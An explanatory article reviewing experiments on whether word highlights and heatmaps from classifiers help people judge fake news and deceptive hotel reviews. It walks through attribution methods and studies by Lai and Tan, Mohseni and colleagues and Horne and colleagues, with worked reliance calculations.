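# Do machine highlights help people detect misinformation?

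## What a highlight is and how researchers measure its effect

Misinformation detection means judging whether a text, such as a news story, review or social media post, is false or misleading. Software can help by giving a verdict on the whole text, such as "false" or "genuine". It can also mark the words, sentences or passages it treats as relevant. These marks are called highlights, and a heatmap is a highlight whose shade shows how much weight a model gave each word. Designers hope that readers who can see the basis for a verdict will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested this on members of the public, journalists and professional fact-checkers. Most of the models they used were weaker than those of late 2026, so findings about readers need to be separated from findings about old software.

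### Four marks on one paragraph

The word "highlight" covers marks with quite different meanings. Here is an invented news item about an invented town:

> Shocking documents reveal that Eastmoor secretly doubled the fluoride in its tap water in March. Furious residents packed Tuesday's council meeting. What loving parent would stay silent? The council has owned the treatment plant since 1998.

Suppose the fluoride story is false, but residents did pack the meeting and the council did sell the plant to a private firm in 2015.

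A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories, here "true" and "false") might mark "shocking", "secretly" and "furious", because those words pushed its output towards "false". A tool that looks for claims worth checking would mark "doubled the fluoride in its tap water in March", because that claim is specific, checkable and important if true. A propaganda detector would mark the question about loving parents as an appeal to emotion. A search tool might find the water laboratory's monthly report and show a highlighted quotation from it beside the story: "Mean fluoride: February 0.7 mg/l, March 0.7 mg/l."

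Only the quotation bears directly on whether the story is true. It is an evidence passage, meaning text from an outside source, and it counts against the fluoride claim regardless of the journalist's tone, though the reader still has to decide whether the report is genuine and covers the right town. The words the classifier highlighted reflect a pattern in its training texts. The mark on the fluoride claim means that somebody should check it, but doesn't predict the result. An emotional appeal can appear in a completely accurate story.

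So a tool can highlight words in a true sentence and miss a false one. The true sentence about the meeting contains the highlighted word "furious". The false sentence about who owns the plant is calm and dull, and none of the four tools highlights it. A reader who assumes that highlighted sentences are false and the rest are true will misjudge both.

### How software chooses the words

Methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output go by the name of feature attribution. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which holds one fixed weight for every word it knows. To judge a text, the software multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs and adds up the results:

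score = Σ (weight of word × count of word)

Suppose a score above zero means "false", and the weights are +1.2 for "shocking", +0.9 for "secretly", +0.6 for "furious", −0.5 for "Tuesday", −0.4 for "council" and zero for every other word. "Council" occurs twice in the Eastmoor item, so the score is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.4, and the verdict is "false". The same weights determine the highlights. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) used a linear model of this kind on hotel reviews and coloured the ten words in each review with the largest weights, regardless of sign. On the Eastmoor item, that rule would also colour "Tuesday" and "council", although their negative weights count towards "true".

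Neural networks have no single weight per word, but researchers can extract something similar in several ways. One way uses attention, a component of some networks that computes a share for each word when combining the words of a text into an internal summary. Words with larger shares contribute more to the summary, and a tool can colour the words by their shares. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, made heatmaps for news headlines this way. They removed very small scores to make the heatmaps clearer, though slightly less accurate.

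Another method uses gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how strongly a tiny change in those numbers would move the output. The software highlights words with large gradients, although no edit a person could make to the text would produce such a tiny change. Deletion methods test actual edits. The software removes or masks one word, runs the model again and records the difference. If the probability of "false" drops from 0.85 to 0.70 without "shocking", then "shocking" scores 0.15. This approach can miss words that have the same effect on the output. If either "shocking" or "secretly" would be enough for the verdict, removing one at a time changes almost nothing, so neither word is highlighted. Shapley methods, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists alongside these techniques, address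 this problem by measuring a word's contribution across many combinations of the other words.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that works on any classifier, however complicated. They called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It builds a small linear model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text:

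1. Generate many variants of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every variant and record its output.
3. Give each variant an importance that depends on its similarity to the original, so that near-copies count most.
4. Fit a linear model, limited to a handful of words, that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.
5. Colour those words according to their weights in the linear model.

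The fit minimises Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is a variant, f(z) the classifier's output, g(z) the linear model's prediction and π(z) the importance from step 3. The resulting weights describe the classifier only near the text in question. If the classifier's output varies erratically even there, no short list of weights will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring how closely the linear model fits the classifier and showing that figure to the user.

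All these methods score words one by one, which suits a classifier that reacts to style. But checking a claim against evidence depends on matches between two texts. A highlight on "March" in the story means little unless it is linked to the corresponding phrase in the laboratory report. Sun therefore also studies highlights that link a phrase in the claim to a phrase in the evidence.

### Faithful highlights and plausible ones

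Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation, such as a highlight, faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have one quality without the other. For example, a classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training, but LIME revealed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. These highlights look absurd, but they are useful because they expose a classifier that would fail on other texts. Highlighting "God" and "church" instead would have looked more plausible but hidden the fault.

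Researchers usually test faithfulness by editing the text. If the highlighted words drove the model's verdict, removing them should make the model much less confident (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should leave the verdict unchanged (sufficiency). Neither test is conclusive, because a text with words removed is unlike the texts the model was trained on. Plausibility usually means agreement with the words that human annotators would mark. Sun compared several types of highlight on faithfulness and plausibility and found that some scored well on one but worse on the other, with the greatest difference for the linked phrases.

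Better performance by readers does not prove that a highlight is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a heatmap colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Readers would soon learn to distrust verdicts that come with coloured punctuation, and their accuracy would rise, even though the colours would have no connection with how the model works. Asking people to predict the model's next output tests their understanding more directly. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, with 64 people and an image classifier. Those who saw heatmaps on example pictures predicted the classifier's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not.

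Even a highlight that correctly shows what a model uses can mislead readers about which features are related to the truth. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a well-trained model uses age to correct the reading, and attribution methods then mark age as important. In news, the same might happen with a celebrity's name. If gossip stories contain the word "shocking" whether or not they are true, a good classifier will discount the word when the name is present, and the name will be highlighted although it is unrelated to whether the story is true. Haufe and colleagues report that linear weights, gradients, LIME and Shapley values can all produce this error.

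A newer way to make highlights is to ask a chatbot to quote the suspicious words. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the quoted words are the ones that led to the chatbot's verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human preferences may make explanations of this sort less faithful, and that most evaluations of them measure only plausibility.

### What researchers count

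Accuracy is the percentage of items that a person judges correctly. Reliance is the percentage on which the person's answer follows the machine's. Lai and Tan call this second percentage "trust", but most later work uses the word for an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires and which can differ from people's behavior. Reliance can help or hurt accuracy, so researchers split it by whether the machine was right. Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

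Researchers need to measure both accuracy and reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is right on 66.7% of items and users who follow it on 66.7% of items. Those users reach 100% accuracy if they override only the machine's mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only its correct verdicts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI advice, all chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance.

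The order of events also affects what an experiment can measure. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, then saw the machine's advice and could revise, so researchers could count who switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only initial disagreements are informative, since a person who already agrees with the machine gives no sign of having relied on it. Two measures use these disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched, out of those where they began wrong and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their answer, out of those where they began right and the machine was wrong. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object that people in such experiments may cling to their first answer, and that in many real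 settings nobody records an independent judgement before the machine's advice appears. This is the case for readers of a news page that already has highlights on it.

Complementarity, where a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone, is a demanding standard. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and observed that in every one the machine alone would have been more accurate than the two together.

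Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier work on automation, distinguishes two errors. A commission error is accepting a wrong flag, as when a reader disbelieves the sentence about the Eastmoor meeting because "furious" is coloured. An omission error is missing a problem because no flag appeared, as with the sentence about the treatment plant. Because an omission error involves no advice to accept or reject, experiments can detect it only by comparing participants with people who worked without the tool. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) made that comparison for software that warns of errors in prescriptions. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants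 missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

### A hundred claims

An invented example shows how these measures relate and how a single accuracy figure can mislead. A machine judges 100 claims true or false and gets 80 right. One group of readers judges the same claims unaided, and another judges them after seeing the machine's verdicts with highlights.

| Correct answers | Machine right (80 claims) | Machine wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
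|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided readers | 50 (62.5%) | 10 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| Readers with highlights | 70 (87.5%) | 4 (20%) | 74 (74%) |

Total accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, but accuracy on the 20 claims where the machine errs falls from 50% to 20%. Because each claim has only two possible answers, every wrong answer on those 20 claims matches the machine's, so overreliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Underreliance is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Overall reliance is 86%, since readers follow 70 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones.

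There is no complementarity here, because the machine alone scores 80%. In the formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues, final accuracy equals the machine's accuracy plus the correct overrides minus the mistaken ones, which here gives 80 + 4 − 10 = 74. They also warn that accuracy can rise merely because people follow the machine more often. The example fits this closely, since someone who followed 86% of the verdicts at random, without reading the claims, would score about 72%.

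Now give the same readers a machine that is right half the time, and suppose that their success rates in the two columns stay as they were. Unaided readers average 62.5% and 50%, which comes to about 56%. Readers with highlights average 87.5% and 20%, about 54%. Highlights have become harmful, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The break-even point lies where the gain of 25 percentage points on correct verdicts balances the loss of 30 points on wrong ones:

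25 × p = 30 × (1 − p), so p = 30/55, or about 55%

where p is the machine's accuracy. Above 55%, highlights raise total accuracy in this example; below it, they lower it.

Real readers may well adjust to a machine that keeps failing, so the break-even point is only a guide. The calculation still helps in interpreting old experiments, because experimenters often choose p. Mohseni and colleagues arranged their news stories so that the machine was wrong once after every three correct predictions, which fixed its accuracy at 75%. Bansal and colleagues picked items on which the machine did about as well as people. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and used word highlights on book and beer reviews and written explanations for law-school admission questions. The explanations often raised accuracy when the machine was right and lowered it when the machine was wrong, and the two effects nearly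 cancelled out. If people had responded the same way to a more accurate machine, there would have been a net gain. The column percentages describe how people respond, at least for that display and task, while the total also depends on the model.

### The comparison a good experiment needs

An experiment that compares readers given a verdict and highlights with readers given neither cannot isolate the effect of the highlights, because the verdict alone may explain any difference. A better experiment randomly assigns people to five groups that judge the same items: no help, the verdict alone, highlights alone, the verdict with highlights, and the verdict with highlights on randomly chosen words.

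Comparing the verdict alone with the verdict plus highlights measures what highlights add once people have been given an answer. Comparing highlights alone with no help shows whether highlights improve readers' own judgement when there is no answer to copy. This second comparison works only if the colours don't reveal the verdict, so Lai and Tan used the same colour for words that pointed in either direction. They calculated reliance only for the groups that saw a verdict, because people cannot follow an answer they have not seen.

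Random highlights act as a placebo. They add as much colour to the page as real highlights but carry no information, so any effect the two share must come from the presence of marks. Lai and Tan included a group that saw random highlights and found that even these made people follow the machine more often.

Researchers have to analyze items the machine got right separately from items it got wrong, which requires enough machine errors to measure. A reader who judges 20 items sees five errors if the machine is 75% accurate, but only one if it is 95% accurate. As models improve, experimenters have to include more of their mistakes than readers would normally see, so overall accuracy on the test will understate how well people would do in ordinary use. Reporting readers' accuracy separately for the two kinds of items solves this, because anyone can then combine the two rates using the current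 model's accuracy.

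## Highlighted words in deceptive hotel reviews

Lai and Tan ran an experiment close to this design, released the results as a preprint in 2018 and published them in 2019. The texts were hotel reviews, not news, and the highlights came from a linear classifier with 87% accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence about misinformation.

### Real guests and imagined stays

The reviews came from a collection that Myle Ott and colleagues had built for research on deception. It contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 reviews written by people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who made up their stays. "Deceptive" here means that the writer was never a guest, though the review can still describe the hotel accurately by chance.

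Lai and Tan trained the classifier on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for the experiment. Their participants, all in the United States, also came from Mechanical Turk. Each joined one of nine groups of 80 people and judged 20 reviews, so five people in every group judged each review. They earned a dollar plus two cents for every correct answer, and took about 11 minutes on average. That is little money and time for a hard task, but accuracy did not fall towards the end of the session, as it might have if people had stopped trying.

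One group saw the ten words with the heaviest weights highlighted in a single colour, and another saw them as a heatmap in shades of blue. A note explained that classifiers use these words to decide whether a review is genuine, but not whether each word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review. Two further groups instead saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training set, with their labels.

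| What participants saw | Accuracy | Share of verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | – |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | – |
| One-colour highlights | 55.9% | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – |
| Verdict | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Verdict and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Verdict and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | 79.6% |

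Unaided participants did about as well as random guessing. Both kinds of highlight improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Someone judging 20 reviews would get about one more right with the heatmap, about two more with the machine's verdict alone, and about four more with both. No group came near the 87% accuracy that participants could have reached by copying every verdict.

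Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from highlights alone depended a lot on the practice round, and might not have appeared without it. In that round, everyone judged three reviews, with the same display as in the main task, and then learned the right answers. One of the three was deceptive and had many highlights on the word "my". A participant later said they had looked for reviews with a lot of "my" and "I", because those had been the deceptive ones in the practice round. If others did the same, they were applying a rule from a labelled example, and the highlights only made the words easier to spot.

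### Why random highlights also worked

Adding the real heatmap to the verdict raised reliance from 64.4% to 78.7%. Adding a heatmap that highlighted the same number of randomly chosen words instead raised it to 73.4%. So uninformative highlights produced 9 of the 14 percentage points, nearly two thirds of the effect. Lai and Tan interpret the remaining 5 points, a statistically significant difference, as a sign that people got something useful from the real weights.

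Participants also seemed easily impressed by statistics. Lai and Tan gave some of them a false figure for the machine's accuracy. Those who read that it was right about 50% of the time, which would make its verdicts worthless, still followed 74.5% of them, 10 points more than people who saw no figure. When the figure was written as "correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance fell to 66.8%, close to the level without a figure. Apparently many participants took any statistic as a recommendation and did not work out what 50% meant unless it was put in plainer terms.

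### Right verdicts and wrong ones

The two averages for the group with the verdict and heatmap are enough to split its reliance by whether the machine was right. Let a be the share of right verdicts that people followed and b the share of wrong ones. People answer correctly when they follow a right verdict or reject a wrong one, so:

accuracy: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

reliance: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

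Adding the equations gives 1.74a + 0.13 = 1.512, so a is about 0.79. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.26b − 0.13 = 0.062, so b is about 0.74. I derived these values from rounded averages, but they agree with the 79.4% and 74.1% that Lai and Tan plot in their paper. Participants followed the machine nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and the difference was not statistically significant.

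Their accuracy rose anyway, because wrong verdicts were rare. People who saw the verdict alone followed 65.1% of right verdicts and 60.0% of wrong ones, so the heatmap added about 14 percentage points to both rates. Of every 100 reviews, 87 had a right verdict and 13 had a wrong one. Following another 14% of each group gained about 12 correct answers and lost about two, which accounts for the net gain of 10.6 points in the table.

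The same arithmetic shows how little judgement the participants needed. Someone who followed a random 78.7% of the verdicts, without reading any reviews, would have scored about 71%, and participants who saw the heatmap with the verdict scored 72.5%. For participants who saw only the verdict, random following at the observed rate would have given about 61%, and they scored 61.9%. Both groups beat random following by a little more than one point, so almost all of the heatmap's benefit came from making people follow the verdicts more often. If people responded the same way to a machine that was right half the time, the heatmap would not improve their accuracy.

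Some of the agreement counted as reliance in these percentages is coincidence, since a person who ignored the verdict and guessed would still have matched it about half the time. Each group also made only about 208 judgements on reviews with wrong verdicts (13% of 1,600), so a difference of a few points between groups on those reviews may be noise.

People who saw the heatmap deferred to the machine about as often as people who saw its true accuracy. The group that saw the accuracy followed 81.1% of right verdicts and 69.8% of wrong ones, and distinguished the two somewhat better than the heatmap group, a significant difference. The breakdown therefore doesn't support Lai and Tan's suggestion that a heatmap may be better than a statement of accuracy because it produces similar results with less pressure to conform.

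Participants who saw the verdict and heatmap made more errors by trusting the machine too little than by trusting it too much. Out of 100 reviews, they got about 18 wrong by rejecting a correct verdict and about 10 wrong by accepting an incorrect one. Because they had almost no ability to judge the reviews themselves, they were usually wrong when they overruled the machine.

### Teaching people what the words mean

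Explaining the highlighted words first might help people who can't interpret them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, using the same collection of reviews. The word "Chicago" is one of the classifier's strongest signs of deception, but few readers would guess why from the highlight alone. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places.

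The researchers made two kinds of tutorial. One was a list of six guidelines from earlier research, for instance that genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room and that deceptive ones contain more superlatives. The other was a set of ten training reviews. Participants judged each one, then saw the answer, the machine's prediction and the ten words it had weighted most heavily, this time with words associated with deception in red and words associated with genuine reviews in green. Some participants got random reviews. Others got reviews that an algorithm had picked, either to cover as many important words as possible or to repeat important words at intervals, as in spaced repetition for learning vocabulary.

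Sixteen graduate students tried the tutorials first, thinking aloud as they went. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. Seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One of them recited that "husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive but could find no "rhyme or reason" in it.

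Lai and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 480 new participants from Mechanical Turk in six groups of 80. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), includes this work and gives the exact scores.

In the first experiment, people judged 20 reviews without help, either after a tutorial or with no training. Untrained people scored 54.6%, and the trained groups scored between 57.8% and 60.9%. Only the guidelines and the random examples had a statistically significant advantage over no training, and carefully selected examples did no better than random ones. The random examples produced the highest score but the lowest rating, with 61% of participants calling them useful. For the combination of guidelines and selected examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, and the score was 59.2%.

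For the second experiment, everyone took that combined tutorial and then judged reviews with different amounts of help:

| Help during the task, after a tutorial | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| One-colour highlights | 57.8% |
| Two-colour highlights | 70.7% |
| Two-colour highlights and verdict | 72.3% |
| The same, with guidelines available | 70.5% |
| The same, with guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% |

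One-colour highlights now had no significant effect, and people scored slightly lower with them than without. This fits the earlier suspicion about the practice reviews. Once everyone has had proper training, highlights that don't show whether a word suggests a genuine or a deceptive review seem to provide no further benefit.

Two-colour highlights raised accuracy by 10 points, and adding the classifier's verdict made no significant difference. Lai and colleagues conclude that such highlights are enough, and that they leave people more in charge of the decision than a verdict would. But the highlights may have helped by revealing the verdict. The classifier reaches its verdict by adding up word weights. The highlights show the ten heaviest words in red and green, with darker shades for heavier weights, so a reader can often work out the verdict from which colour dominates. In one of the paper's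 examples, seven words are red and three are green, and the verdict is "deceptive". A participant could score well by counting colours, with no understanding of deception, which would also explain why the explicit verdict added so little. The experiment had no group that saw the verdict without highlights and none that saw random colours, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

In another encouraging result, people who saw the verdict with two-colour highlights after the tutorial followed 77.5% of right verdicts and 61.1% of wrong ones. The gap was 16 points, compared with 5 for people who saw the verdict and heatmap in the 2019 experiment, although overall accuracy was almost identical. If the machine were right 60% of the time, the same rates would give about 62% accuracy after the tutorial and 58% for the earlier group. But the two groups were in separate experiments and saw different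 colours, so the improvement may not be due to the tutorial. Of the 320 people who saw two-colour highlights, with or without a verdict, 26 outscored the machine on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with two of 480 in the first experiment. Some of the 26 were probably lucky, since the machine made fewer than three mistakes on a typical set of 20.

The third experiment gives the clearest estimate of what training adds to highlights. Participants saw highlights without a verdict, and half of them first trained on example reviews. Lai and colleagues also compared the linear classifier, here 86.3% accurate, with BERT, a neural network that was 90.9% accurate. They made one set of highlights from BERT's attention and another with LIME.

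| Source of highlights | No tutorial | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, two colours | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT with LIME, two colours | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT with attention, one colour | 54.1% | 58.2% |

Training helped with every kind of highlight, by 4 to 9 points. BERT was more accurate than the linear model, but its highlights were less useful. Lai and colleagues attribute this to BERT's complexity. A linear model relies on the same words across reviews, so people can learn them, while BERT's important words vary more from one review to the next. The colour-counting explanation would predict the same ranking, because ten weights from a linear model account for much of its verdict, LIME's weights only approximate BERT's verdict, and attention doesn't show which verdict a word supports.

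None of these tutorials told people why each highlighted word mattered. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) used language models to propose reasons why 30 words predicted the label. The proposed reason for "Chicago" was that fake reviews often use prominent place and brand names. Plausible reasons can be false, so Qu and colleagues tested whether the whole set of proposed patterns helped the same models classify reviews. The best model's accuracy rose modestly, from 66.9% to 69.6%. They also report that the patterns improved people's understanding of the cues.

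### From hotel reviews to news

Lai and Tan warn against treating their task as a stand-in for detecting fake news, which is harder to define, does not divide neatly into two classes and requires fact-checking. They also point out that a fraudster could copy a genuine review word for word. The copy would be deceptive, but highlights could not distinguish it from the original because the wording would be identical. Outside evidence can expose a false news story because its content is false, but a classifier's word weights do not provide that evidence.

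These cues work poorly on other collections of reviews. Qu and colleagues note that a fake review of a Houston hotel is likely to mention Houston, so "Chicago" would no longer be a sign of deception. The classifier reached 87% accuracy on test reviews from the same collection it was trained on. Four language models from 2025 did worse, scoring between 55% and 67% on these reviews without being given examples. Those models are weaker than the best of late 2026, but their scores suggest that the older classifier succeeded because it learned patterns specific to this collection.

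Fake reviews have also changed, and highlighting telltale words can only help if the newer ones still contain such words. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better.

Findings about how people respond to highlights are more likely to carry over to news than findings about the words themselves. Nothing about hotels explains why random highlights would make a verdict more persuasive, or why people would misread a 50% accuracy figure. There is little direct evidence from news. A bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *Using Back-Propagation based Highlights as an Explanation in Human Fake News Detection*, compared readers with and without word highlights. Average accuracy was higher with highlights, but the difference was not statistically significant,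 so they may help modestly or not at all.

Following the machine may well do more harm with news than with hotel reviews. The hotel participants started at chance and had almost no relevant knowledge, so they had little to lose by following a machine that was 87% accurate. News readers sometimes know the subject. A resident of Eastmoor who remembers the sale of the water treatment plant can spot the false sentence about its owner unaided, and would be worse off if a confident verdict of "true", backed by a few highlighted words, changed their mind.

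## Keyword heatmaps for people sharing and reporting news

News readers bring opinions and some knowledge to a story, so they may respond to highlights differently from people guessing about hotel reviews. Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019) ran an early test with 654 people from Mechanical Turk in *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*. Each participant read three to five political news articles without the outlet's name and rated them from 1 to 10 for reliability and bias.

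One group saw only the article's text. A second group also saw a line of bold red text under the article, giving the chance that it was reliable or biased. These percentages came from two classifiers that use features such as emotional tone, subjectivity and sentence complexity. The third group saw the article with the percentage, a list of the four most important features, and four to eight highlighted examples of them in the text. The highlights marked examples of features such as subjective language and did not show a weight for each word.

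| Type of article and rating | Text only | With percentage | With percentage, features and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (higher reliability rating is better) | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable (lower reliability rating is better) | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Biased (higher bias rating is better) | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |
| Unbiased (lower bias rating is better) | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

The reasons made the most difference for unreliable articles. The percentage alone had no significant effect on their ratings, but with features and highlights the average rating was about half a standard deviation lower than in the unaided group (the standard deviation measures how widely readers' ratings varied). The significant gains on reliable and biased articles were smaller, between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, and on reliable articles the percentage alone did at least as well.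 Ratings of unbiased articles did not change significantly. Horne and colleagues suggest that a tool can mark a biased phrase but has little to mark in a balanced article. Since the third group received the feature list and highlights together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

It also can't show what happens when the machine is wrong, because the classifiers gave no wrong or even uncertain ratings on these articles. Five raters, including four of the paper's authors, had chosen articles on which they all agreed, using criteria that included emotional tone and subjective statements. The classifiers used similar features. So whenever participants moved closer to the machine's rating, they also moved closer to the right answer. The set contained no calmly written falsehood that the machine rated incorrectly, like the sentence about Eastmoor's treatment plant.

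Horne and colleagues conclude that some readers benefit more than others, but the evidence for this is thin. People who often shared news on social media rated unreliable articles at 6.25 unaided and 4.25 with the full display, while people who never shared news went from 4.5 to 3.75. The frequent sharers improved most but still ended up slightly less accurate than those who never shared. On reliable articles, the percentage alone raised the average rating from 6.7 to 7.6 among people who read news several times a day and lowered it from 6.4 to 5.6 among people who never did. Neither contrast was statistically significant. Of 24 tests of whether the machine's effect depended on news habits and attitudes, only two were significant, and both concerned trust in mainstream media. At the 5% threshold, about one of 24 tests would be significant by chance.

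### A queue of true and fake stories

Mohseni and colleagues (preprint 2020, published 2021) set a task closer to everyday use and included machine mistakes. Participants went through a queue of news stories, half of them fake. Each story appeared as a headline with related articles that they could open. They could share a story as true, report it as fake or skip it, and they finished once they had shared 12. For each story they shared, they also had to pick at least one related article that represented the headline. As on a real news feed, they were not told after each choice whether they had been right.

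The headlines and labels came from Snopes, a fact-checking website, and the related articles came from Google searches. To train the models, Mohseni and colleagues gave every article the same label as its headline. An article debunking a false rumour would be labelled fake, along with the articles spreading it.

The machine's verdict was an average over four models. The first used only the headline and was 72.00% accurate. The second also used the related articles, with attention scores for whole articles and sentences, and was 76.04% accurate. The third was a set of decision trees trained to imitate a neural network, which allowed estimates of how much the headline, the articles and their sources each contributed. It was 72.08% accurate. The fourth weighted the words of each article by their relevance to the headline. Together the models were right on 73.65% of test stories, which is worse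 than the second model alone. Mohseni and colleagues combined them anyway to compare different kinds of explanation.

In the experiment itself, the researchers fixed the machine's accuracy at 75%, with the wrong verdicts evenly divided between true stories called fake and fake stories called true. There were five groups:

- no machine help;
- the verdict, with the machine's confidence in it;
- the verdict with keyword heatmaps on the headline and related articles;
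- the verdict with charts of how much each article and source contributed, plus the three most important sentences of each article;
- the verdict with all of these explanations.

Participants with a machine to help them had to click to see its verdict. Mohseni and colleagues recruited 220 people from Mechanical Turk and removed 19 who spent less than ten minutes on the task or barely used the interface. The remaining 201 spent an average of 32 minutes on the stories.

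### One more true story in twelve

True stories made up 68.4% of what unaided participants shared and 75.05% of what the group with all the explanations shared. That is about nine true stories in every 12 shared, instead of eight. The p-value for this difference was 0.050, right at the conventional limit for statistical significance. The group with explanations also did significantly better than the unaided group at reporting, and 73.8% of the stories they reported were fake.

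However, these people did not do significantly better than those who saw the verdict without explanations, so the verdict may account for the whole gain. They also did no better than the machine. Half the stories in the queue were true, and the machine mislabeled true and false stories equally often, so 75% of the stories it labeled true were true. Someone who shared only those stories, without reading them, would have matched the group that saw all the explanations.

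Participants could in principle have beaten the machine by combining its verdicts with their own judgement. The odds that a story was true were 68.4 to 31.6, or 2.16 to 1, if an unaided participant chose to share it, and 3 to 1 if the machine called it true. In an evenly mixed queue, if people and the machine made mistakes independently, the odds for a story that passed both tests would be:

2.16 × 3 ≈ 6.5 to 1, or about 87%

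People and machines probably mistake some of the same rumours for true stories, which would make the real figure lower. But participants could skip any number of stories, so they were free to share only those that they believed and the machine classified as true.

### Did the heatmaps prevent overtrust?

The paper's title refers to preventing overtrust, and the main evidence for this comes from the group that saw keyword heatmaps. Mohseni and colleagues measured trust and understanding in three ways. They asked participants to guess the machine's verdict before seeing it during the last four stories, and to estimate its accuracy on a slider at the end. They also calculated how often participants' decisions to share or report agreed with the machine.

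| Display | Estimated accuracy of the machine | Agreement with the machine | Correct guesses of its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.05% | about 0.70 | in between |
| Verdict and heatmaps | 45.55% | 0.51 | 54.65% |
| Verdict and charts | 58.70% | about 0.70 | in between |
| Verdict and all explanations | 50.38% | about 0.70 | 62.20% |

Mohseni and colleagues argue that the heatmaps showed people that the machine relied on keywords, and that people then trusted it less because this seemed a poor way to detect fake news. Written comments support the first claim. When asked to describe the machine's reasoning, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict.

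But there was little overtrust to prevent. The machine was right 75% of the time, and every group's average estimate of its accuracy was 16 to 29 points too low. The heatmap group's estimate was the furthest off, although it differed significantly only from the chart group's.

Lower agreement is an improvement only if people are rejecting wrong verdicts. Even if the heatmap group rejected all of the machine's mistakes, out of 100 stories they would have followed 51 correct verdicts and failed to follow the other 24. A group with agreement of 0.70 would have failed to follow at least five. So unless skipping changed the machine's accuracy on the stories that remained, the heatmap group must have failed to use many correct verdicts, which suggests underreliance. Mohseni and colleagues do not report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts, so it is unclear whether people also became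 better at spotting mistakes.

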